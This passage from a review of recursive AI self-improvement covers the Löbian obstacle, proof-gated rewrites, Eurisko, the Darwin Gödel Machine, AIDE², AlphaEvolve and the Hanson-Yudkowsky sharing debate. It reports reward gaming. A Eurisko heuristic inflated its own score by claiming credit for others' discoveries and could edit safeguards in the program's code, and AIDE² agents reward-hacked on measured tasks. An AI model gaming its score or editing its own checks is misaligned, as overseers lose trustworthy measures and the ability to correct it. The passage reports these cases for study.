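The AI would therefore have to work out its own safety proof for everything the successor might do. That defeats the purpose of building a successor, which is supposed to find actions and proofs the original AI hasn't thought of. The AI can't approve the successor even if the successor is safe, and even though it follows the same rule as the AI. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

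### Ways round the obstacle

An AI can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker formal system, because a strong system can prove that some weaker ones are sound. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that an agent can prove its successor's system consistent only if that system proves strictly less than the agent's own. The successor then has to choose a still weaker system for the next AI, so a seed AI that took this route would be able to prove less with each generation.

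Weaver first considers an easier case, in which an AI builds an assistant that only proves theorems. If the assistant reports a proof of *A*, the AI can conclude that *A* is provable, but not that *A* is true. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it has already concluded that the check will succeed. The AI's programmers could fix this by letting it treat "*A* is provable" as permission to do whatever *A* would permit. However, the AI might instead prove that "either *A* is true or *A* is provable" without being able to prove either half. That should be enough to act on, but the new rule doesn't cover it.

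To deal with such cases, Weaver calls a statement assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. His extended system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't block this because the system has no general rule for inferring *A* from "*A* is assertible". The programmers then tell the AI to act on assertible statements as it would on proven ones. This works, but the system still never proves that its theorems are true. The programmers assume that when they give the AI this rule.

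A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve, since the AI has to endorse all of the successor's future judgements in advance. Weaver suggests that the successor could be allowed to think but not act, which turns it back into a theorem-proving assistant. For an AI that modifies itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits. It could then improve how it searches for proofs, for example, but not the code that decides when to act.

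Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless line of independently acting agents, each able to justify switching on the next, without their powers of proof falling below a fixed level. Weaver calls these constructions clever but "nonstandard", and adds a nonstandard one of his own. In his version, each handover uses up one unit of trust, so each agent has a number one higher than its successor's. If the first agent's number were an ordinary one such as 1,000, the line would end after 1,000 handovers. Weaver instead uses symbols with no definite value and adds an axiom for each handover, stating that one symbol is one more than the next. Any finite set of these axioms is consistent, so the whole set is too, although no ordinary numbers could satisfy all of them. Each agent proves only that success is assertible, at a depth of nesting given by its undefined number, which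 is weaker than proving that the goal will be achieved.

An agent that reasons with probabilities can avoid the obstacle altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent can approve a successor without proving that all the successor's conclusions will be true, but it gives up the certainty that made proof attractive.

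### Improvements that no proof can reach

An AI that accepts only proven changes will miss some good ones, however long it searches. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies automatic "gates" that take an old program and a proposed replacement, and always either accept or reject the replacement. It proves that if the programs can be of any kind and run for any length of time, no gate can both accept every improvement and reject every other change.

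The proof constructs a program that contains a copy of the gate and uses it to evaluate the program itself. The program performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Hiding the gate's code might stop somebody from building such a program, but the program would still exist in principle. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help either, if its chance of error must be at most one in three on every input.

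A self-improving program that accepts only changes it can prove are improvements, like the Gödel machine, never accepts a bad change if its proof system is sound. But Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a new program is better can require proving that the old one would never have solved a problem, and no proof system can prove all the true statements of that kind.

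Schmidhuber didn't worry much about limits like these, because humans can't prove such improvements either. But people often adopt improvements without proof. Moser and colleagues describe their theorems as worst-case results, which don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for narrower purposes. The theorems don't show how many of the missed improvements would matter in practice.

### What the proof leaves out

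A proof that a rewrite raises utility shows that it is an improvement only if the utility function captures what the machine's makers want. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. If its makers had wanted a general problem solver, they would have written down the wrong goal, and the proof would show only that the rewrite served that goal.

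Even with a reasonable measure, a series of proven improvements can make a program worse. Moser and colleagues describe a benchmark with a time limit. In an example with ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly to score. The next solves one task quickly, fails another completely, and remains slow on the other eight, so it scores 1 but can solve only nine tasks. After five such updates, each of which provably raises the score, the program scores 5 and can solve only five tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

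The axioms about the world can be wrong too. Schmidhuber says that formal proof still makes sense in an uncertain world, because the machine can reason about probabilities and prove statements about expected reward. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that the starting assumptions behind those probabilities are arbitrary, so proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This objection is strong against proofs about how a robot will fare in a city, for example, but weaker against the sorting rewrite, where the result depends almost entirely on the code and the hardware. Even there, hardware sometimes fails, and Schmidhuber accepts that a realistic machine could prove only that its statements are true with some probability.

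### Finding the proofs

The Gödel machine's searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time based on its initial probability, which is lower for longer programs. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions might have a probability of 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. The search could then take around 10<sup>20</sup> times as long as the program itself needs to write the proof. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in a technical sense that ignores constant factors, however large. Yampolskiy considers this kind of search infeasible in practice.

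Language models offer a much faster way to look for proofs. AI can now prove nontrivial theorems without human help at crucial points, so an objection that Schmidhuber had to answer in the 2006 version of his paper no longer applies. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that language models write both the changes to a system and the proofs that the changes are acceptable. A small, separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

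Amin's working example is a stack of interpreters (programs that run other programs), where a program can change the rules that the level above uses to run it. Each change needs a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The system accepted a new rule that treats a list beginning with a number as a multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result. The criteria for accepting changes can also change, but only if the level above accepts the change.

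The proofs in this example show that a change preserves existing behaviour, which is less than Schmidhuber's machine has to prove. A seed AI could use such proofs to check that a faster routine still gives the right answers. But better proof-writing doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle or supply proofs where none exist.

Improvements to neural networks are especially hard to prove. A programmer can often prove that a faster piece of low-level code performs the same calculation as the old one. But whether a different mix of training data will produce a better model depends on what the network learns from it, and researchers normally find out by training the network and measuring the result. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the proof with statistical evidence that a change improves a specified measure, which gives a weaker guarantee. The self-improving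 systems that Zhang and colleagues review also work without proofs, some using statistical estimates and others, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, using benchmark tests.

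## Programs that test their own rewrites

An AI that can't prove a rewrite is an improvement can run the new version, score it, and keep it if it scores better. Since about 1980, researchers have built programs that work roughly this way, and many have raised their own scores. It is harder to tell whether they also became better at improving themselves.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, distinguish a system from its improver, which is whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies the changes. Leaving out the feedback that guides the changes, they describe one round of improvement as:

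*X*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *I*<sub>*k*</sub>(*X*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Here *X*<sub>*k*</sub> is the current version of the system and *I*<sub>*k*</sub> is the current improver. The system can get better for many rounds while the improver stays the same, which is weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. To test the improver, researchers have to run the old and new improvers on the same starting system with the same budget, then compare how much each one improves it.

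### Eurisko

Lenat's Eurisko used rules of thumb, called heuristics, that could rewrite one another. The program gave each heuristic a number for its worth. Heuristics that led to valuable discoveries gained worth, and the program relied on them more.

In 1981, Lenat used Eurisko to enter a national tournament of the science fiction game Traveller, in which players designed fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget and fought each other. The program simulated battles between fleets and used the results to change both the designs and its own design rules. It settled on a large number of slow, heavily armoured ships, and won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Eurisko found a new design and won again. Lenat stopped entering after the organisers said they would end the tournament if he won a third time.

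Eurisko's measure of worth was less reliable than its simulated battles. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because the heuristics could edit the program's code, including any safeguard he wrote. He eventually put a small part of the code off limits.

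Eurisko's share of the credit for the success is also unclear. During the work on Traveller, Lenat looked through the results about every 12 hours of computing, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. He didn't publish the code, so other researchers couldn't rerun the program without him.

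Lenat and John Seely Brown later argued that part of the apparent creativity of AM, Lenat's earlier program for exploring mathematics, came from the programming language it used, Lisp. AM made small changes to short pieces of Lisp code, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that many of these changes happened to produce meaningful concepts. Eurisko could change its improver, but nobody compared its later heuristics with its original ones from the same starting point. Lenat concluded that such programs needed far more general knowledge, and in 1984 he began a long project to write that knowledge down.

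### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models made this kind of program practical again, because they can generate sensible changes to code instead of mutating it. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. It began as a short program that prompted a language model for better versions of another program and kept the highest-scoring one. The researchers then ran this improver on its own code and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs.

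STOP's score therefore measured the improver itself. With GPT-4, the rewritten improver did better than the original, including on tasks that weren't used to improve it, but repeated rewriting with the weaker GPT-3.5 made the average result worse. The loop was the same for both, so whether it worked depended on the model, which STOP couldn't change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a coding agent, a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. They started with a deliberately simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The system also had an archive, which at first contained only this agent. Each round of the loop had four steps:

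1. The system chose a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and the record of a task it had failed, and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent edited its own code to make the improvement, which created a child.
4. The child attempted a set of programming tasks. It joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

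The choice of parent was random, with each agent weighted by the formula:

*w* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the proportion of tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of working children it has. An agent that solves half of the tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no children, but only 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.05. The system favours strong agents but keeps returning to weaker ones that it has hardly tried. This proved useful, since the ancestors of the best agent included two that had scored worse than their own parents, one of them created in round 56 of 80.

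The agents could change anything in their own scaffold, but the weights, the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the benchmarks stayed fixed. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. To save money, the researchers tested each child on 10 tasks at first, and on more only if it did well.

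After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might make. The agents learned to replace one passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

The researchers also ran three restricted versions of the system for comparison. The Polyglot scores in this table are for a smaller set of tasks, on which the first agent scored 14%.

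| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row shows the results when the first agent had to make all the edits. The gains soon tapered off, and the final SWE-bench score was 11 points lower than the full system's. Only 32.5% of the children the first agent produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. This suggests that the later agents had become better at editing agents as well as at solving the benchmark tasks.

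However, the full run cost more than the others for the same number of rounds. On SWE-bench, it took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the version without self-editing and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from spending more on each agent. The researchers repeated the Polyglot run three times and got consistent scores, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

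The improved scaffold also helped other models, but more on SWE-bench than on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the new one, although the loop had used an older Claude model. The scaffold developed on Polyglot hardly helped other models there, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 35.6% to 36.8%. The run ended after 80 rounds with the agent still behind the best commercial ones, and the researchers left open whether it would have caught up in a longer run.

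### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine tends to select high-scoring agents as parents, but the agent that solves the most tasks may not have the best-performing descendants. Wang and colleagues introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine later in 2025 to address this problem. Liu and colleagues report that this work showed the mismatch between an agent's current score and its descendants' productivity.

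*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to develop. The machine pools the test results of each agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks but its clade averages 45%, while another solves 40% and its clade averages 55%. The machine would usually develop the second. For each clade, it randomly draws a success rate from the range that fits the results so far, then develops the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw and is tested more.

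Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true long-run productivity of every clade could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate productivity from the few descendants it has produced, and those estimates depend on how it searched. An agent with good descendants may not be a good improver, since they may have inherited a good scaffold. A further successor, the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), compares results across tasks and family lines to decide what to change.

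### Three systems from 2026

Three systems from 2026 test the improver more directly. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², built by the company Weco AI. The third system is MetaRSI-v1, described in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

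| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | How far scores rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | The code that does the tasks and the code that makes the edits | Weights, tasks, scoring, choice of parent | Reviewing papers: 0 to 0.71. Designing robot rewards: 0.06 to 0.37. Full Polyglot: 8.4% to 26.7% |
| AIDE² | The scaffold of a research agent | Weights, tasks, scoring and, in the main run, the agent that made the edits | Average grade: 0.703 to 0.778 |
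| MetaRSI-v1 | Training data, scaffold, weights, and its policies for changing them | The final evaluation | 26.2 points over five rounds |

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its benchmark testing the same skill that self-editing needs. That is reasonable for coding, but an agent that got better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code as a result. Hyperagents therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits into one program that can rewrite both. The tasks were to predict whether a conference would accept a paper and to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. Part of the improvement in predicting paper acceptance was trivial, because the first agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format.

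The researchers tested the improver by freezing the editing part of an evolved agent and giving it 50 rounds to develop agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original agent's editing part produced no gain, and neither did one from a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to paper review and robotics. The editing part from Hyperagents raised the score from 0 to 0.63. When the researchers transferred only the editing part, the gain was 0.62, compared with 0.10 when they transferred only the part that did the tasks.

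This is good evidence that the improver had improved. Among other things, it had started recording scores and notes on which changes had worked, so that later versions didn't repeat old mistakes. But the advantage shrank in a longer test, in which both evolved and original agents rewrote themselves for 200 rounds. The evolved agents progressed faster, but they reached 0.64 and the original agents reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

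AIDE² has an inner agent, which tries to improve pieces of code within a fixed budget, and an outer agent, which rewrites the inner one. The inner agent sees one set of scores while the outer loop selects on another, which makes it harder for the inner agent to game the selection. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, the last at step 85. The final grade was 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks not used for selection, although the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of them.

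One of the main changes gave the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. This made prompts up to about 50 times shorter, so the agent could try more ideas for the same money. The agents also became less prone to reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what it is meant to measure. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%.

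In the main run, Weco's agent did all of the rewriting, so the improver didn't change. To find out whether an evolved agent would be better at rewriting, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They started from the step-47 agent and did three runs of 50 steps with Weco's agent as the improver and three with the step-47 agent improving itself. The final grades averaged 0.782 with Weco's agent and 0.780 with the step-47 agent. Grades got close to their final level in about 20 steps with the step-47 agent, compared with 40 with Weco's, but the researchers consider three runs too few to show a difference.

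MetaRSI-v1 shows the clearest advantage from revising the improver over several rounds. One language model plays every role in the loop and can add training data, edit its scaffold or retrain its weights. After each round, it can also revise its policy for choosing among these changes. According to Liu and colleagues, a revised improver added 7.2 points in the second round, while the unrevised one added 4.9 from the same starting system. After five rounds, the total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points, respectively. The budgets were equal apart from the resources used to revise the improver, which the researchers counted separately. Gains shrank over time in both cases, so progress can slow even with a better improver.

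### Why the gains level off

A better scaffold mainly makes fuller use of the abilities in a model's weights. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 40 tasks and no chance of solving another 60. If the scaffold makes repeated attempts and always recognises a correct answer, the model will solve on average 12 tasks with one attempt at each, about 30 with four and almost 40 with sixteen. Further attempts add almost nothing. A better editing tool might let the model solve a few of the other 60 tasks, but only if the model can do every step they require.

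The model's limits also affect the search for improvements, because the model has to identify why an agent failed, devise a fix and write the code. A better scaffold only partly makes up for poor ideas. The first gains tend to be the easiest because researchers often start from a very basic agent. Once the loop has added the obvious tools and fixed the obvious faults, the remaining improvements are likely to be smaller and more specialised.

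Small improvements are expensive to detect. If an agent solves about half of 60 tasks, chance gives its score a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Halving the smallest gain a test can detect takes about four times as many tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine project, testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so 240 tasks would have cost around $1,400 per candidate. Without more testing, the program will increasingly accept changes that scored well by luck and reject some that were good.

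The results of AIDE² fit this account. Its main run ended at 0.778, and both sets of runs in the ignition test ended at almost the same average grade, whichever agent was the improver. A new scaffold may not be able to raise this model's grade much further on these tasks and budgets, though the runs were too short to be sure.

Self-editing also has a theoretical limit. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the model, the tasks and the feedback as fixed resources. An ordinary program with access to the same resources could simulate the entire loop, including the archive and any changes to the improver, so self-editing can't produce an agent that solves problems no such program could solve. This limit is very loose because it ignores how long the program takes, and practical systems probably level off well before reaching it.

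Retraining the weights would remove one of these obstacles, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest it as a next step for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But it would make each round slower and more expensive. MetaRSI-v1 can already retrain its model, and its gains still shrink, so fixed weights can't be the only reason gains shrink.

### Higher scores without improvement

A loop can raise its score without improving the program. The program may exploit a flaw in the measure, as Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic did, or adapt to the test tasks in ways that don't help with others. The score can also rise through luck alone. If a loop produces 80 equally good agents, each able to solve 40% of tasks in the long run, and tests each of them on 60 tasks, the best score will typically be around 55%.

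The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 or so Polyglot tasks that guided its search, but its best agent solved only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent did equally well on both, so almost a third of the apparent gain came from luck or from changes that suited those tasks. Retesting the best agent on the full benchmark showed that the rest of the gain was real.

Many studies take fewer precautions. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined the evidence in 114 papers on self-improvement. Only 58% evaluated the final system entirely on tests that were not used to select it, and 53% reported any uncertainty for their main result. The evidence that improvers themselves get better is weaker still. About a quarter of the papers claimed such an improvement, but only a third of all the papers compared their system with an alternative on an equal budget.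 Without that comparison, a self-improving system may look better only because it used more computing power.

### The sceptics' claim

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI architecture "has ever demonstrated sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". He writes that every experiment designed to test the idea has produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles.

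The second statement was already wrong when El Louadi made it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, published six months earlier, was still finding better agents after round 56. AIDE² accepted its seventh improvement at step 85, and MetaRSI-v1 made gains over five rounds. El Louadi also cites as evidence that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models gain less and less from extra reasoning steps, but a model that reasons longer about a question hasn't changed itself.

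The evidence better supports his first statement. These systems worked without human help during a run, but people had built the first agent, picked the tasks and designed the scoring. None of the systems set itself new goals, and the longest runs lasted days or weeks. Hyperagents states that its results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

The successes also come mostly from areas where a computer can check the answers. Tan and colleagues surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on a checkable target, such as a test suite or an answer key. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification" (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). An AI that can't tell whether its latest change was good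 may get stuck after a single round.

Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. He has co-founded a company to build a self-improving AI, so he has a financial interest in the idea. Even so, he told Schlak in mid-2026 that he saw only about a 10% chance of having one within two years and a 50% chance within five.

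## Reusing code from other components

Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine builds on its parent's code. A self-improving system can also use one of its own routines in several components, or take an improvement from a different system.

### One routine in many components

Suppose an AI has ten components that all search its memory. If they share one search routine, the AI has to make and test each improvement to it only once, instead of ten times. Self-encapsulation is most useful when one of the components is the improver, because a faster search then also helps it find the next improvement sooner.

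The gain depends on the routine's share of the running time. If the shared search takes 40 seconds out of every 100, doubling its speed saves 20 seconds, and the whole system runs 1.25 times as fast. Doubling it again saves only 10 of the remaining 80 seconds, which speeds up the system by a further factor of 1.14.

| Speed of the routine | Time in the routine | Total time | Gain from this doubling | Overall speed |
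|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 s | 100 s | – | 1.00 |
| 2 times | 20 s | 80 s | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 times | 10 s | 70 s | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| 8 times | 5 s | 65 s | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| 16 times | 2.5 s | 62.5 s | 1.04 | 1.60 |

Programmers know this rule as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the fraction of the original running time that the routine takes, and *s* is how many times faster the routine becomes. However large *s* gets, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*), which is 1.67 in this example.

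The gains compound, but they also shrink. Suppose the improver divides its time in the same way and needs ten days to find the first rewrite. If every rewrite is equally hard to find, the second takes eight days, the third seven and the fourth six and a half. No later rewrite of the routine can bring the time below six days.

To do better, the AI has to work on something else. After two doublings of the search's speed, the rest of the system takes 60 of the remaining 70 seconds. If another routine accounts for 30 of those 60, doubling its speed makes the whole system 1.27 times as fast, while doubling the search's speed a third time makes it 1.08 times as fast. The AI therefore needs a supply of new parts worth improving, much as in Yudkowsky's ladder question. Amdahl's law also covers only speed, so it doesn't limit the value of improvements the AI might find because its search returns more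 relevant memories.

### Why evolution can't tidy up

Yudkowsky's comparison between evolution and human designers in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* is relevant to code reuse, though he wrote little about the topic directly. Evolution often puts old parts to new uses. He suggested that human thought relies on vision and the other senses partly because the brain circuits for them already existed. He also cited evidence that the circuitry for recognising faces helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise.

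On this account, evolution can't refactor. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by replacing ten similar routines with one shared routine. Refactoring may bring no benefit at first, and the system may not work at all while the change is half finished. A programmer can accept that because later improvements will be easier. Natural selection has no foresight, so it can make a series of dependent changes only if every step is an advantage in itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that human designers can plan a coordinated upgrade of several components. A seed AI could do the same with its own code.

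However, an AI doesn't gain this advantage just by being able to edit itself. A loop that keeps only the changes that immediately raise the AI's score will reject a reorganisation that wouldn't raise the score until ten rounds later, just as natural selection would. The Darwin Gödel Machine partly avoids this problem by keeping lower-scoring agents in its archive.

### The dispute over sharing

Many AI projects will advance together if they can easily use one another's improvements, but one could get far ahead of the rest if they can't. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) disagreed about which outcome was more likely.

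Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which develops a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and he had a skilled team working on this. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

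He expected AI to develop in the same way. He used "architecture" for an AI's most important and least modular features, and "content" for its small, modular ones. New technologies tend to start in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, and he wrote that "loners who start all over from scratch rarely beat established groups." If AIs had similar architectures and improved mainly by adding content that worked in all of them, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind.

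Yudkowsky replied that almost nobody in AI was sharing content in 2008. People who wrote a new chess program or data-mining system didn't buy ready-made knowledge to put in it. If two AIs with different designs each formed a concept of an apple, they would store it in different forms, and neither could directly use the other's. He thought the same barrier applied to code improvements, so an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code.

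General algorithms would be easier to trade, but the AI buying one would have to understand it and fit it into its own design. An AI that could do this could already do AI theory, and Yudkowsky thought a fast takeoff might well start before there were many such AIs. He made an exception for AIs deliberately built on the same code so that they could trade improvements.

In 2002, Yudkowsky observed that later AI programs had reused hardly any of Eurisko's ideas. Apparently not even Lenat's next project had used them. This surprised Yudkowsky because ordinary programmers were used to "hoarding design patterns and code libraries". He guessed that Eurisko's closed source code and complicated design had put people off. He also blamed a habit of treating each new idea as possibly the one key to intelligence, and dropping it when it turned out not to be.

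Hanson attributed the lack of sharing to incentives. Academics cared more about publishing papers than about making their systems compatible with other people's, while commercial developers tried much harder to match standards. If he was right, sharing should have become more common as AI turned into a business.

The two also disagreed about how far one project could get on its own insights. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its effectiveness by about a million. He thought this was nowhere near enough for a small project to overtake the world, and he saw no sign in the history of AI of insights coming that quickly. Yudkowsky argued that free trade between AIs would not protect people, because nobody could install the improvements they traded in a human brain.

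### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has produced code that Google then used to train the models AlphaEvolve runs on. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. An engineer supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, along with some others as inspiration.
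2. It prompts Google's Gemini language models to suggest changes.
3. It runs and scores the new program.
4. It adds promising programs to the database.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small low-level program that performs one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by dividing them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Engineers could either search for a good size every time the shape changed or spend months writing a general rule by hand. AlphaEvolve developed a general rule in days, using half of the matrix shapes that researchers had collected from Google's users, and the researchers kept the other half for testing. With this rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

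Amdahl's law explains why a 23% kernel speedup cut training time by only 1%. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. For that to save 1% of total training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5%.

AlphaEvolve's other early results at Google were of a similar size. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year when the paper was published. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the core calculation in most language models, by up to 32.5%, and found a simplification for one of Google's AI chips that other design tools later found independently.

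Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with better language models, so progress on Gemini helps AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve also helps to train Gemini, but a training run that costs 1% less produces, at best, a very slightly better model. On these early figures, the feedback factor of this loop was probably tiny.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described a tool in regular use. It helps design the next generation of Google's AI chips, which will include one of its circuits. In two days, it also found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This gain is much bigger than Google's 1%, perhaps because Klarna was optimising a whole model and specialists had done less work on it. The update includes no new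 figure for Gemini's training time, which would be the best evidence of whether the loop has become stronger.

Other systems reuse their own output more directly. In *ForgeKernel* (2026), AI agents try to beat an existing kernel, and their result becomes the one to beat in the next generation. The first kernel can come from an expert library. By default, the agents can measure the existing kernel but can't see its source code, so they learn what speed is possible but can't copy the method. In another test, a single agent running Claude Opus 5.5 could read the previous generation's code and worked for about 24 hours per generation. Only the kernel changed between generations, so this was weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

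### How improvements spread between projects

AI converged on a common architecture, as Hanson expected. Novikov and colleagues note that most modern neural networks are transformers. A faster way to compute attention can therefore help almost every AI company that hears about it and can adapt it to its own chips.

AlphaEvolve's design also spread quickly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source systems of the same kind that followed it. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), appeared five months after AlphaEvolve and matched or beat its published results on five of nine benchmarks.

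Other developers then built on the copies. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) adapts OpenEvolve to write kernels for graphics chips, the hardware that most AI runs on. Its main change is to give the model error logs, timings and hardware details after every attempt, as well as a score. It took only ten months to get from Google's announcement to an open-source imitation and then to a specialised tool for making AI run faster. This is close to Hanson's picture of a community making many small additions to a shared design.

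Companies can also sell access to an improver without sharing its code. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to customers, including Klarna, the video game company Kuro Games and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Each customer can keep its optimised code private.

Yudkowsky was right that many gains stay local, but the main reason is now secrecy rather than incompatible designs. The leading companies build similar systems, but they withhold much of their training code and the weights of most of their best models. A rival that obtained this code could probably use a good deal of it.

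The effect of sharing also depends on how fast it is relative to takeoff. When a new model takes months to develop, a five-month delay is short, and competitors can stay fairly close to the leader. If one AI went far beyond the human level in a few weeks, the same delay would leave every other project behind. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest if takeoff is slow for other reasons.

### Sharing between lineages of agents

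The Darwin Gödel Machine does not share improvements between branches of its family tree. If an agent on one branch develops a better editing tool, agents on the other branches have to invent it again. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that shares improvements across branches.

The system starts each round by choosing two parents from its archive. It ranks agents by this score:

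score = *a* × √*n*

Here *a* is the agent's performance, and *n* is its novelty, which measures how different the set of tasks it solves is from the sets its four most similar neighbours solve. An agent with a performance of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, while one with a performance of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.16, so the weaker but more unusual agent ranks higher.

Both parents then receive a shared file of experience, which contains each parent's scaffold changes so far, its attempt at a task it failed, a log of what it did and the result. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, OpenAI's o1 suggests improvements and each parent rewrites its own scaffold to produce a child, but the child can now include ideas from the other branch.

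Weng and colleagues compared this with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents.

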